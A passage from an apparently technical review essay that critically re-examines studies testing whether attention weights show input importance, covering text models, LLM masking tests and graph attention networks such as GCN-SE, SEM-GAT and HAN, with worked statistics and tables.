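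However, low correlations also appear where attention is clearly useful. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted outcomes such as death within a year or readmission to intensive care. Attention raised the recurrent model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by roughly ten percentage points. Yet the Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.24 to 0.49, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for a simple encoder.

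A more serious objection is that Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, though most words in a text hardly matter. The result therefore mostly reflects how attention ranks unimportant words. Suppose five words determine how a 179-word review is classified, attention ranks these five correctly at the top, and the other 174 fall in random order. Only 880 of the 15,931 pairs include at least one of the five, so the expected correlation is just 0.06.

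Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from unimportant words can lower the correlation, but they offer two replies. First, the same noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, except on language inference. This is not decisive, because gradients and leave-one-out both track the same output and could agree about tiny effects that attention misses. The second reply is stronger. The simple encoder reached much higher correlations on the same texts, so having many unimportant words does not by itself make the correlation low. Jain and Wallace still leave open whether attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

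The same problem affects other measures and newer models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares scores from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, with the effects of editing tokens (words or pieces of words) in two current language models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, and the suspected cause is noise among the many low-scoring tokens.

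*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a further objection, from Neely and colleagues, that correlating attention with another importance measure can test attention only if that measure is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little agreement among a range of importance measures, so attention's disagreement with one of them proves little. Jain and Wallace had themselves said that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth. The objection is stronger against correlations with gradients than against those with leave-one-out, because a gradient estimates the effect of changing an input, whereas leave-one-out measures the actual effect of removing a word, even if that effect isn't all there is to the word's importance.

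### Masking tests in large language models

None of the 2019 figures apply to large language models, which have dozens of attention layers with dozens of heads in each. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer has 1,152 attention weights for each pair of tokens. Researchers now mostly use masking to compare ways of turning those weights into one number.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, hid parts of a prompt from every layer and head and measured the change in the probability of the model's original response. One of their two scores is a top-*k* test with five items. The other hides random sets of items, each containing about half of the total. If $v_i$ is 1 when item $i$ stays visible and 0 when it doesn't, $\tau_i$ is the item's importance score and $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, the test computes

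$$\rho\Big(f(v),\; \sum_i \tau_i v_i\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation over the random sets. This reduces the problem of the noisy tail, because the correlation compares whole sets, whose effects depend mostly on the few items that matter.

Averaging attention over all heads and layers gave poor results on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model correctly identified the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game, but its averaged attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 random maskings each. The resulting scores predicted the effects of masking about as well as a method that runs many new maskings for every response. Attention weights evidently contain a good deal of information about these effects, but the coefficients came from masking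 experiments, so the result doesn't support reading a large raw weight as a sign of importance. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the weights of individual heads in the same way, to predict the effect of masking regions of an image.

How the weights are combined can make a large difference even without such training. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions about short passages. They hid up to 20% of each passage, once starting with the tokens that each method ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest, and compared the damage to the answers. A score near zero means the ranking is no better than random. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, scored 0.082. Taking the strongest head in each layer and multiplying those values across layers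 scored 0.315, close to the 0.323 of a method that needs more computation because it traces the output backwards through the network.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested whether attention needs information about the messages themselves. In four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, they set the vectors that tokens send to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention gave the worst ranking of the four they compared. Multiplying each weight by the size of its vector helped, as it would have for node Q, whose neighbour Z had a small weight but a large message. The best ranking also took direction into account:

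$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the vector from token $j$ and $o_i$ is the attention layer's output at token $i$. The cosine is negative when the vector points against the output, so a token with a large attention weight can still push the output in the opposite direction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from their main test. These tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, receive a great deal of attention but carry almost no meaning, and deleting them would have distorted the comparison between rankings. When the researchers gradually shrank the start marker's vector to zero in Llama 3.1-8B, the model's predictions became steadily worse. A masking test that included the marker would therefore rate it as important, although it contains no information about the text.

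## The first tests on graphs: yearly snapshots and street scenes

In 2021, Fan and colleagues tested the disputed claim that attention indicates importance on networks for changing graphs. They wrote that researchers who built such networks often presented attention as an explanation but rarely checked that it matched importance. In 2023, Panagiotaki and colleagues adapted Fan's test to a network that estimates a vehicle's movement. Both studies concluded that attention indicates importance, but their published results support a weaker claim.

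### One weight per snapshot

Fan and colleagues use graphs that come as a series of snapshots. In their data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, each node is an author and each snapshot covers one year. An edge joins two authors who published together that year, and the task is to predict each author's research area.

Their network, GCN-SE, runs two graph convolution layers on every snapshot and condenses the result for snapshot $t$ into a single number $c_t$. A small network then turns the list of these numbers, $c$, into a list of weights, one per snapshot:

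$$w = \phi\big(W_2\, \delta(W_1 c)\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $\delta$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\phi$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another pass through graph convolution layers gives each snapshot a set of node descriptions $Z_t$, and the network classifies the nodes from the weighted sum

$$Z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t Z_t$$

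Unlike the weights in a graph attention network, these weights are the same for every author in a given year, so the experimenter has no heads, layers or neighbourhoods to combine. They also don't sum to 1, because the sigmoid treats each snapshot separately. All ten years could have a weight of 0.9, and one year's weight can rise without any other falling.

### Correlations on four datasets

Fan and colleagues ran the test described earlier, retraining a baseline network with one snapshot's frozen weight set to zero at a time. With ten snapshots and 20 repetitions, that takes about 220 training runs per dataset. They then repeated the procedure with weights that decay exponentially into the past. These came from RNNGCN, a network that Yao and Joe-Wong (2020), in *Interpretable Clustering on Dynamic Graphs with Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, had designed for the same kind of data. The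 correlations between weight and fall in accuracy were:

| Dataset | Nodes | Time steps | GCN-SE weights | Decaying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-3 | 4,257 authors in three areas | 10 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| DBLP-5 | 6,606 authors in five areas | 10 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Reddit | 8,291 posts, linked by shared keywords | 10 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Brain | 5,000 cubes of brain tissue, linked by similar activity | 12 | 0.48 | −0.03 |

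All four correlations for GCN-SE are positive, and Fan and colleagues conclude that its weights indicate how important each snapshot is to accuracy.

Ten or twelve time steps are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, though. Fan and colleagues don't name the coefficient they used. If it is Pearson's, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 over ten points, or about 0.58 over twelve, to differ from zero at the 5% level. Only the correlation for DBLP-3 does. The 95% interval for DBLP-5 runs from −0.32 to 0.82, so the true relation could be anything from mildly negative to strongly positive.

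Together, the four results are more convincing than three of them are individually. Combining them with the standard method, Fisher's transformation, and giving longer series more weight yields an average correlation of 0.52, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.73. The same calculation for the decaying weights gives −0.09, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.27. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats time steps and datasets as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, and DBLP-3 and DBLP-5 come from the same bibliography.

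Noise in the accuracies may instead have made the correlations too low. Fan and colleagues test on a tenth of the nodes, which for DBLP-3 is about 426 authors. At an accuracy near 77%, chance alone moves the accuracy of one run by about two percentage points, and the average of 20 independent runs by about half a point. Removing one year out of ten may well change the accuracy by less than that.

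On some of these datasets, the attention weights also added little to performance. The version of GCN-SE that weights snapshots by their edges alone scored 66.8% on DBLP-5, the same as an ordinary graph convolutional network that merges all the years into one graph. On Reddit, which has four classes, the two scored 30.4% and 29.7%. The gap was large only on the brain data, at 47.3% against 38.2%. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the hockey and baseball posts applies here too. When a model gains almost nothing from its attention weights, a high or low correlation between those weights and importance is weak evidence about whether attention shows which inputs matter.

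### A larger weight removes a larger term

A more basic problem is that a positive correlation could arise even if GCN-SE's weights did not reflect how informative each snapshot is. Setting $w_k$ to zero removes the term $w_k Z_k$ from the weighted sum. If all the $Z_t$ were equally large and equally informative, masking the snapshot with the largest weight would always remove the most, even if the weights were random. The baseline network is also trained with the weights already in place, so it learns to depend on the snapshots with large weights.

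The decaying weights are a partial reply. They went through the same masking and retraining, and if the arithmetic of the sum were enough to produce a correlation, they should have shown one as well. They didn't. Retraining probably explains why, since a network that loses a heavily weighted snapshot can learn to get the same information from the others. (Retraining also avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on.)

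The reply is only partial because the decaying weights are so lopsided. Yao and Joe-Wong update the graph at each step by keeping a share $1-\lambda$ of the accumulated past and adding a share $\lambda$ of the new snapshot:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\hat{A}_{t-1} + \lambda A_t$$

where $A_t$ is the table of edges formed at step $t$. On DBLP-5 the decay rate $\lambda$ was 0.5, so the last of the ten snapshots has half of the total weight and the last three have 87.5%. None of the first five has more than 1.6%. A Pearson correlation with such weights depends mostly on what happens when the last snapshot or two are removed, and it hardly registers differences among the rest. GCN-SE's weights could pass where these fail simply by being more even.

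A better control would shuffle GCN-SE's own weights among the time steps. If the shuffled weights correlated with their removal effects as strongly as the original weights did, the sum would explain the result. Each shuffle would need about 220 more training runs, which may be why nobody has reported this control for GCN-SE.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) uses a control that takes less computation. The paper's method explains why a network has flagged an edge in a changing graph as suspicious. To test an explanation, it measures how far the detector's output falls when the snapshot identified in the explanation is removed. It then divides this by the measured fall when a random snapshot is removed, so a ratio of 1 means the explanation did no better than chance. For GCN-SE, the equivalent would be the loss of accuracy from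 masking the top-weighted year divided by the average loss over all years. A correlation doesn't give this ratio. It can be 0.76 whether masking the top year loses ten times as much accuracy as the average or only 2% more.

### Snapshots of known importance

Fan and colleagues also built artificial graphs so they could control which snapshots mattered. At each time step, two nodes had a 10% chance of forming an edge if they had the same label and a 0.5% chance if they didn't, so the edges gave information about the labels. 5% of the nodes changed label at each step. When Fan and colleagues deleted 10%, 20% or 50% of the edges at steps 3, 8 and 9, GCN-SE's weights for those steps fell, and they fell further when more edges were missing. When Fan and colleagues made some classes much more densely connected at steps 1, 4, 5 and 8, the weights for those steps rose.

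Deleting edges makes a snapshot sparser as well as less informative, so the weights might have responded to the number of edges. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they gave the nodes random labels at chosen steps and generated edges from those labels. This kept the expected number of edges about the same but made the snapshots useless for the prediction. The weights for those steps dropped below average.

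These experiments concern importance in the data, because Fan and colleagues controlled how much information each snapshot carried about the labels but never measured how much a trained network relied on it. They are good evidence that the weights respond to informative snapshots, and arithmetic inside the weighted sum can't explain the results. But the size of a weight alone doesn't show whether a snapshot helps. In one experiment, only step 7 carried any information about the labels. Its weight rose noticeably, but the weights of the useless steps stayed close to their values on the original graph, where those steps were useful.

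Single training runs were less reliable than averages. Fan and colleagues altered the brain data so that the snapshots repeated every three steps. The weights from each run also followed a three-step cycle, but the low points fell at different steps in different runs, and only the average over runs gave a clear pattern. Their correlations also use averaged weights, so they don't show that any one trained model's weights reveal which inputs matter to that model.

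### Attention that chooses matching points

In the other study, a lidar scanner on a car uses a laser to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, producing a cloud of points several times a second. Panagiotaki, De Martini and colleagues (2023) built the graph attention network that matches these points from one scan to the next in *SEM-GAT*.

SEM-GAT first groups the points into objects of a known class, such as a pole or a stretch of fence. It then draws edges between points in the two scans that might be the same spot, allowing a match only within the same class and within two metres. The last attention layer gives each candidate match from point $p_i$ to point $p_j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, and the network adds up the matches in a matrix

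$$H = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(p_i - \bar{p})(p_j - \bar{p}')^\top$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{p}'$ are the centres of the two clouds. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, extracts the rotation from $H$, and the change in position follows from the rotation and the two centres.

This is an unusually favourable case for reading attention as importance. No layers come after the weights, so the experimenter doesn't need to combine them with anything. The weights were also trained to agree with the true matches, which Panagiotaki and colleagues computed from the car's recorded positions. They penalised the network for any disagreement, as well as for errors in the final estimate.

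Masking one class of object also affects the others less here than on most graphs. Messages in SEM-GAT travel within an object, from an object's centre to a single node at the scanner's position, and between candidate matches of the same class. The scanner node sends no messages back, so removing all the poles should leave the attention weights on the fences unchanged, whether the experimenter deletes the poles from the input or sets their last-layer weights to zero. The published results are consistent with this, since the two kinds of masking changed the error by nearly the same amount for most sets of classes.

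### The street-scene test

Panagiotaki and colleagues ran SEM-GAT on eleven recorded drives, numbered 0 to 10, from the SemanticKITTI dataset, three of which had also supplied the training data. For each drive, they ranked the classes by average attention. Poles or sidewalks ranked first in every town and country drive, with averages between 0.49 and 0.60. Fences ranked first in the one highway drive, where the scans contained hardly any poles or sidewalks.

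Buildings ranked low, although they are large and don't move. Panagiotaki and colleagues attribute this to the dense points on a building, which make it hard for the network to pick out the most important parts. A possible mechanism is the softmax, which makes a point's weights sum to 1 over its candidate matches, so when many candidates lie close together, each gets a small share. A class's average attention may partly reflect how densely packed its points are.

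They also masked all points on corners and all points on flat surfaces, in addition to the single classes and the sets of three and five described earlier. They measured the effect of removal with the average absolute discrepancy, which is the mean absolute change in rotation error (in degrees) plus the mean absolute change in position error (in metres).

This discrepancy rose with the Jensen-Shannon distance between the attention weights before and after masking. Panagiotaki and colleagues describe a strong linear correlation for individual classes and consider it proof that attention weights are valid indicators of importance. In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *Towards Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations*, Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze more cautiously called the results initial and wrote that further experiments were essential.

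### What the distance between attention distributions measures

In the workshop paper, Panagiotaki and colleagues froze the attention weights, removed those of the masked set and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions before and after. This distance therefore depends only on how much attention the masked set had.

To see why, let $P$ be the original distribution of attention over all the matches, and let $p$ be the share held by the masked matches. After masking, those matches have zero attention, and the other weights are divided by $1-p$ so that they sum to 1. Call the new distribution $Q$, and let $M$ be the average of $P$ and $Q$. The squared distance is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from $P$ to $M$ and from $Q$ to $M$.

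For a masked match, $M$ is half of $P$, so the ratio of $P$ to $M$ is 2. For any other match, that ratio is $2(1-p)/(2-p)$, whatever the match's own weight. With base-2 logarithms this gives

$$D(P\|M) = p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

The masked matches contribute nothing to the other divergence, since $Q$ is zero there, and for the remaining ones the ratio of $Q$ to $M$ is always $2/(2-p)$:

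$$D(Q\|M) = \log_2\frac{2}{2-p}$$

Taking the mean of the two and then the square root gives the distance:

$$d(p) = \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\log_2(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2-p)\log_2(2-p)}$$

The distance depends only on $p$, the masked set's total share of the attention, and not on the individual weights. It is about 0.07 when the masked set held 1% of the attention, 0.23 when it held 10%, 0.56 when it held half, and 1 when it held everything. If the remaining weights aren't rescaled, the distance is $\sqrt{p/2}$, which still depends only on $p$.

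So with frozen weights, comparing attention before and after masking measures how much attention the experimenter removed, which was known before the masking, and not how the network reacted. If the network recomputes its attention on the masked input, the distance between the two can also reflect shifts among the remaining weights, but in SEM-GAT those weights should hardly change. Panagiotaki and colleagues took the measure from the dispute over text models, where Jain and Wallace used it to show how far attention could move while the output stayed the same. In that dispute, a large value was evidence against attention as an explanation.

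The plot of distance against change in error is still a masking test, because it compares the effects of removing classes with their shares of attention. But each share is a total, while the ranking of classes used averages. A class with many points can have a large share even if each point gets little attention, and removing the class can change the error simply because it removes many points. Panagiotaki and colleagues consider the number of points in any single class negligible, although they masked classes such as sidewalk, vegetation and terrain.

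The distance also grows with the square root of the attention share $p$ when $p$ is small, so a class with four times as much attention as another gives only about twice the distance. If the change in error is proportional to the distance, it therefore isn't proportional to the attention removed.

### Rereading the table of errors

The published table allows a more direct check because it lists the change in error for each masking on each drive. These are the results for deleting nodes from the input, in hundredths of the combined unit. A dash means the network could no longer estimate the movement.

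| Drive | Top three together | Three random | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.019 | 1.463 | 1.990 | 1.998 | 2.017 |
| 1 | – | 0.540 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.162 |
| 2 | – | 1.011 | 0.610 | 0.589 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 1.888 | 1.251 | 0.339 | 0.311 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 2.424 | 0.181 | 0.945 | 1.034 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 2.592 | 0.137 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| 6 | 0.903 | 0.159 | 1.865 | 1.867 | 1.844 |
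| 7 | 0.837 | 0.034 | 2.099 | 2.108 | 2.281 |
| 8 | 0.374 | 0.156 | 1.169 | 1.183 | 1.166 |
| 9 | 2.220 | 1.096 | 1.057 | 1.067 | 1.057 |
| 10 | 2.314 | 0.331 | 0.590 | 0.696 | 0.560 |

Attention does well in the top-*k* comparison. In eight of the nine drives where both maskings gave a number, masking the three classes with the most attention changed the error more than masking three random ones. If the two sets were equally likely to have the larger effect, a result this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. Counting the two failures as large effects, which seems fair, raises the count to ten of eleven.

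But the random sets weren't a fair match for the top three. On drives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, the random set included cars, terrain or vegetation, and the error changed by at least 0.54. On the other six drives, it consisted of classes such as bicycles, traffic signs and tree trunks, and the change was never above 0.33. Average attention doesn't explain this split well. The random classes on drive 9 had averages of 0.34, 0.12 and 0.10, lower overall than the 0.31, 0.29 and 0.10 on drive 5, yet the change was eight times as large. Cars, terrain and vegetation usually cover a lot of a street scene, so the number of points removed is the more likely explanation. The random set on drive 0, the only one that changed the error more than the top three did, contained vegetation, trunks and terrain.

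Within the top three, attention did not predict the order. The change in error fell from the first class to the second to the third on only one of the eleven drives, drive 2, while random orders would do that on about two. On drives 0, 5 and 7 the order was exactly reversed. Panagiotaki and colleagues acknowledge that the single classes show no clear order and say this is expected because the classes' average attention is so similar. That explanation is reasonable for drive 3, where the averages were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. It is less reasonable for drive 9, where sidewalks averaged 0.55 and terrain 0.44, yet removing the terrain changed the error slightly more. They also cite drive 0 as a case where the first class had the largest effect, but in their table the third class has a slightly larger one.

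The single-class changes are so similar that it is doubtful whether they measure the effect of masking each class. On eight drives, the largest change was at most about 10% above the smallest. The workshop paper reports position errors separately, and on drive 4 the change was 1.112 centimetres whichever of the three classes was masked. Sidewalks, poles and fences differ greatly in size and shape, so such similar changes suggest that the single-class runs had something else in common. A rerun without masking would show whether they did.

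The table shows a similar oddity on drives 0, 6, 7 and 8, where masking the top three classes together changed the error less than masking the first class alone, although the larger set includes that class. The classes may pull the estimate in opposite directions so that their effects cancel, or the single-class runs may have shared an offset that the three-class runs didn't have. Either way, the single-class numbers aren't separate contributions that add up to the joint effect.

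The changes were small. On drives 6 to 10, SEM-GAT's usual errors were 13 to 18 centimetres and 0.23 to 0.32 degrees. According to the workshop paper, masking the first class on those drives changed these errors by 0.15 to 1.0 centimetres and 0.004 to 0.013 degrees, or 1% to 6%. A few well-spread matches are enough to determine a car's movement, and the remaining classes supply plenty.

Differences this small also make the result sensitive to the choice of units, because the combined measure adds degrees to metres. On drive 8, the workshop figures are 0.70 centimetres and 0.003 degrees for the top three classes, and 0.34 centimetres and 0.008 degrees for the first class alone. The top three matter more for position but less for rotation, so which has the larger total depends on how many metres count as one degree.

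If the plot pools points from different drives, these differences affect the correlation less than they should. The single-class changes range from 0.115 on drive 1 to 2.281 on drive 7, a factor of about twenty, but are nearly equal within most drives. A correlation over the pooled points would mainly compare drives with each other, and could be strong even if attention didn't show which classes matter within a drive.

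Panagiotaki and colleagues also masked by setting last-layer weights to zero, and their table for this method shows similar results for single classes, which fall in attention order on one drive of eleven, this time drive 4. But its column for three random classes is nearly identical to its column for corner points. The two agree to three decimals on ten drives, and on drive 10 the values are 9.67 and 9.666. Three random classes and all the corners are very different sets, and the random column is also nothing like the one for node masking, where drive 7 has 0.034 instead of 5.158. A copying error is the simplest explanation, though nothing in the paper confirms it, so it is safer to leave the column out. Taken at face value, it would reverse the main finding, with the random classes changing the error more than the top three on eight of nine drives.

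Corner points received more attention on average than surface points, 0.28 against 0.23. Deleting corner points changed the error more than deleting surface points on eight of the eleven drives, which is consistent with the attention weights but could easily be chance.

### The same test in an office

Two of the researchers returned to the question with a colleague in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025). They trained a graph attention network to recognise places in a simulated office from the objects visible there. The objects were 35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans, 13 plants, 11 couches and 8 paintings, and the only information the network had about each one was its class. Attention clearly helped, as the network's score for matching places (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.72, against 0.61 when they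 replaced the attention layer with another ordinary message-passing layer.

They removed one class of objects at a time, without retraining the model, and recorded the change in this score. They also recorded the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention-based importance of the nodes before and after the removal. After dividing both measures by the number of objects in the class, they found a positive correlation between the two and adopted attention as an explanation.

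Dividing both quantities by the same number can by itself create a correlation. Suppose removing any one class changed the score by 0.08 and the attention distribution by 0.4, so that neither measure distinguished between the classes. After the division, paintings would have 0.010 and 0.050, computers would have 0.0023 and 0.0114, and the correlation over the six classes would be exactly 1.

Their published rankings help show how much of the agreement this explains. Bissessur and colleagues trained the model three times, and attention ranked the classes in the same order each time: couch, plant, trash can, painting, chair, computer. The Spearman correlation between this order and the ranking by removal effect was 0.71, 0.83 and 0.77. (One ranking lists couches twice and leaves out computers, which presumably belong in last place.) Ranking the classes from rarest to most common, without any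 information from the model, gives correlations of 0.60, 0.49 and 0.26. Attention did better in every run, so the shared division probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. But with six classes, a Spearman correlation must be about 0.89 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and no run reached that.

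## Where attention and importance agree on graphs and where they part

In 2026, several research groups ran tests with more units, more data or better controls than these early studies had. Masking the inputs with the most attention usually changed the models' outputs more than masking random inputs did. Correlations over a whole ranking, or across many training runs, were less consistent and ranged from almost zero to 0.96.

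### Neighbouring regions in an electricity forecast

*GraphToolbox* correlates attention with removal effects in a two-layer network that forecasts electricity demand in 12 French regions. The network uses GATv2, a revised attention layer that Brody and colleagues designed to let different receivers rank the same neighbours differently. Its graph joins 14 pairs of nearby regions, and the test covers the 24 directed edges into the eight regions with more than one neighbour.

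Masking replaces a neighbour's inputs with their yearly average, and the removal effect is the average change in the region's forecast. With attention and removal effects both rescaled relative to an equal share, their Spearman correlation was 0.69, so neighbours with more attention tended to affect the forecast more. The uncertainty is large, partly because the 24 edges contain only 16 independent values. The rescaled shares in each region add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. An approximate 95% interval that allows for this runs from 0.31 to 0.88. The correlation also varied by season, from 0.26 in winter, which is too low to distinguish from zero, to 0.81 in summer.

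The ranking covers a fairly small part of what drives the forecast. Masking one neighbour changed a region's forecast by 27 to 146 megawatts, while masking the region's own inputs changed it by 662. In a separate comparison of ten kinds of graph network, the average error was 951 megawatts with edges between regions and 984 without them.

Attention rankings were almost the same across three training runs, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. Rankings by removal effect agreed much less, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.89, which limits how well attention could match them. Since attention stayed nearly the same while the removal effects changed, it must have misranked some neighbours in at least one of the three models. The 0.69 figure is for the average of the three, so a user who trains one model and reads its weights can't count on the same agreement.

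Attention was even less informative on a denser graph that joins all but one pair of regions. Ten of its regions have the same neighbourhood, and the standard attention layer gave all ten the same weights to within 0.00000004 because of how it computes its scores. GATv2 did only slightly better, since the sending region's identity explained 94% of the variation in its rescaled weights. Weights like these may show which regions are influential overall, but they show little about which neighbours matter to a particular region.

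### Attention to kinds of relationship

Some graphs have several types of node, such as the films, actors and directors in a graph built from the film database IMDB. A meta-path is a sequence of node types that defines one kind of relationship. Film–actor–film links two films that share an actor, and film–director–film links two films by the same director. A heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN) builds a graph for each meta-path, runs graph attention inside each one and combines the results using a separate attention weight for each meta-path. Researchers often read the meta-path weights as showing which kind of relationship matters.

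Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, tested that reading on three datasets. On IMDB, the task is to predict a film's genre. On ACM, it is to predict a paper's research category, with papers linked by shared authors or subjects. On DBLP, it is to predict an author's research area, with authors linked by joint papers or by conferences. They also tested HAN-GCN, a version with fixed weights inside each meta-path's graph, which leaves only the attention over meta-paths.

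They measured importance with gradients instead of masking. For each meta-path, they added up the sizes of the gradients of the loss with respect to the node features in that meta-path's graph. They converted the totals into shares and averaged them over the test nodes. After training each model 100 times, they computed a correlation across the runs:

$$\rho\Big(\big[A_m^{(1)},\dots,A_m^{(100)}\big],\ \big[S_m^{(1)},\dots,S_m^{(100)}\big]\Big)$$

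Here $A_m^{(r)}$ is the attention on meta-path $m$ in run $r$, and $S_m^{(r)}$ is its share of the importance.

| Dataset | HAN, Spearman | HAN, Kendall | HAN-GCN, Spearman | HAN-GCN, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DBLP | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Every correlation except HAN's on DBLP is statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that attention tracks importance in only some settings. They suggest that HAN's attention agrees less well with importance because attention within each meta-path's graph can make up for a low weight on the meta-path itself. This explanation fits the results on DBLP and IMDB, but on ACM the correlation was slightly higher for HAN.

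These correlations measure something different from the French one. Each dataset has only two meta-paths, so a rank correlation within one model could only be 1 or −1. The correlation across runs shows whether the runs that gave a meta-path more attention also gave it more importance. Suppose film–actor–film received attention of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three runs, and its share of the importance was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation would be 1, although in every run that meta-path ranked first by attention and second by gradients. The correlation could also be near zero even if the more important meta-path received more attention in all 100 runs, as long as the small differences between runs were random. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures consistency and not necessarily correctness.

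The way the correlation is calculated also partly accounts for the high values. HAN multiplies each meta-path's result by its attention weight, so the gradient through that result is multiplied by the same weight. If nothing else varied between runs, a larger weight would always produce a larger share of the gradient, and the correlation would be 1 regardless of how much the meta-path contributed to correct predictions. The near-zero correlation on DBLP is harder to dismiss, although it could mean only that HAN's weights hardly varied there.

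Jiang and colleagues also changed the attention directly, which comes closer to masking. They either put all the weight on one meta-path, which suppresses the other, or gave both equal weight. On ACM and DBLP, using only the better meta-path worked almost as well as the learned attention, and using only the worse one was much less accurate. On IMDB, HAN-GCN had learned to put nearly all its weight on one meta-path, yet equal weights gave better predictions, even though this model and dataset had the correlation of 0.96. The attention weights there matched the gradients as a measure of what the model relied on, but they were a poor guide to what would help predict a film's genre.

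### Masking the most attended inputs

Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026), in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, ran a deletion test on a much larger scale. Their model sorts photographs into 24 kinds of composition, such as a single centred shape. It divides each photograph into seven regions, treats the regions as nodes and runs graph attention over them. They ranked the regions by outgoing attention, the total weight on a region's messages to all receivers. (Taken literally, their formula adds up the weights that a region gives to others. Those always sum to 1, so every region would score the same, and the program presumably adds up the weights on the region's own messages.)

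On about 9,600 test photographs, they masked regions by setting their vectors to zero, without removing their nodes. They masked each photograph's regions from highest to lowest attention, from lowest to highest, and in three random orders, and recorded the fall in the probability of the predicted categories. The probability fell fastest in the highest-first order and slowest in the lowest-first order. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.145, and between the random and lowest-first curves it was 0.104. Masking only the highest-attention region lowered the probability by 0.180, about five times the 0.037 for a random region.

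Another test kept only three of the seven regions. The model's F1 score was 73.8% with the three most attended regions, not far below the 80.4% it scored with all seven, and 36.9% with the three least attended.

This is good evidence that attention identifies regions the model depends on, but the classifier also receives the region vectors directly, so masking a region removes information that never passes through the attention layer. In addition, the paper's pictures of important regions come from a larger model that adds features from a second image network, whereas the deletion test used the model without those features.

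When Behrad and colleagues trained the model to predict a single composition score for paintings, it gave the regions almost equal attention weights. The weights for power-grid feeders in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* were also almost equal. Any ranking based on such weights depends on very small differences.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, removed either top or random neighbours in a hypergraph, where one edge can join any number of nodes. They rescaled the remaining weights and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class, averaged over ten runs. Their model suits this test unusually well because it computes each class score as a weighted sum of the neighbours' contributions, with no later layers to mix them. Their datasets included NTU2012, which contains three-dimensional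 objects, and Pokec, a social network.

| Neighbours removed | NTU2012, top | NTU2012, random | Ratio | Pokec, top | Pokec, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 12.2 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 9.7 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 3.0 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0419 | 0.0248 | 1.7 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 1.0 |

The ratio of 12.2 is less impressive than it looks because the model gives many neighbours a weight of exactly zero, and removing one of those changes nothing. In one example that Feng and colleagues describe, only 7 of 52 neighbours had any weight. If those seven mattered equally, removing the top one would still have 52/7, or 7.4, times the average effect of removing a random neighbour. A random choice among the neighbours with non-zero weights would be a stricter control. Removing the top neighbour also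 has only a small effect, lowering the probability by about half a percentage point.

Pokec is a weak test for a different reason. About 79% of its users have no neighbours in the hypergraph, and a network that ignores the hypergraph was slightly more accurate than one that uses it (59.7% against 58.7%).

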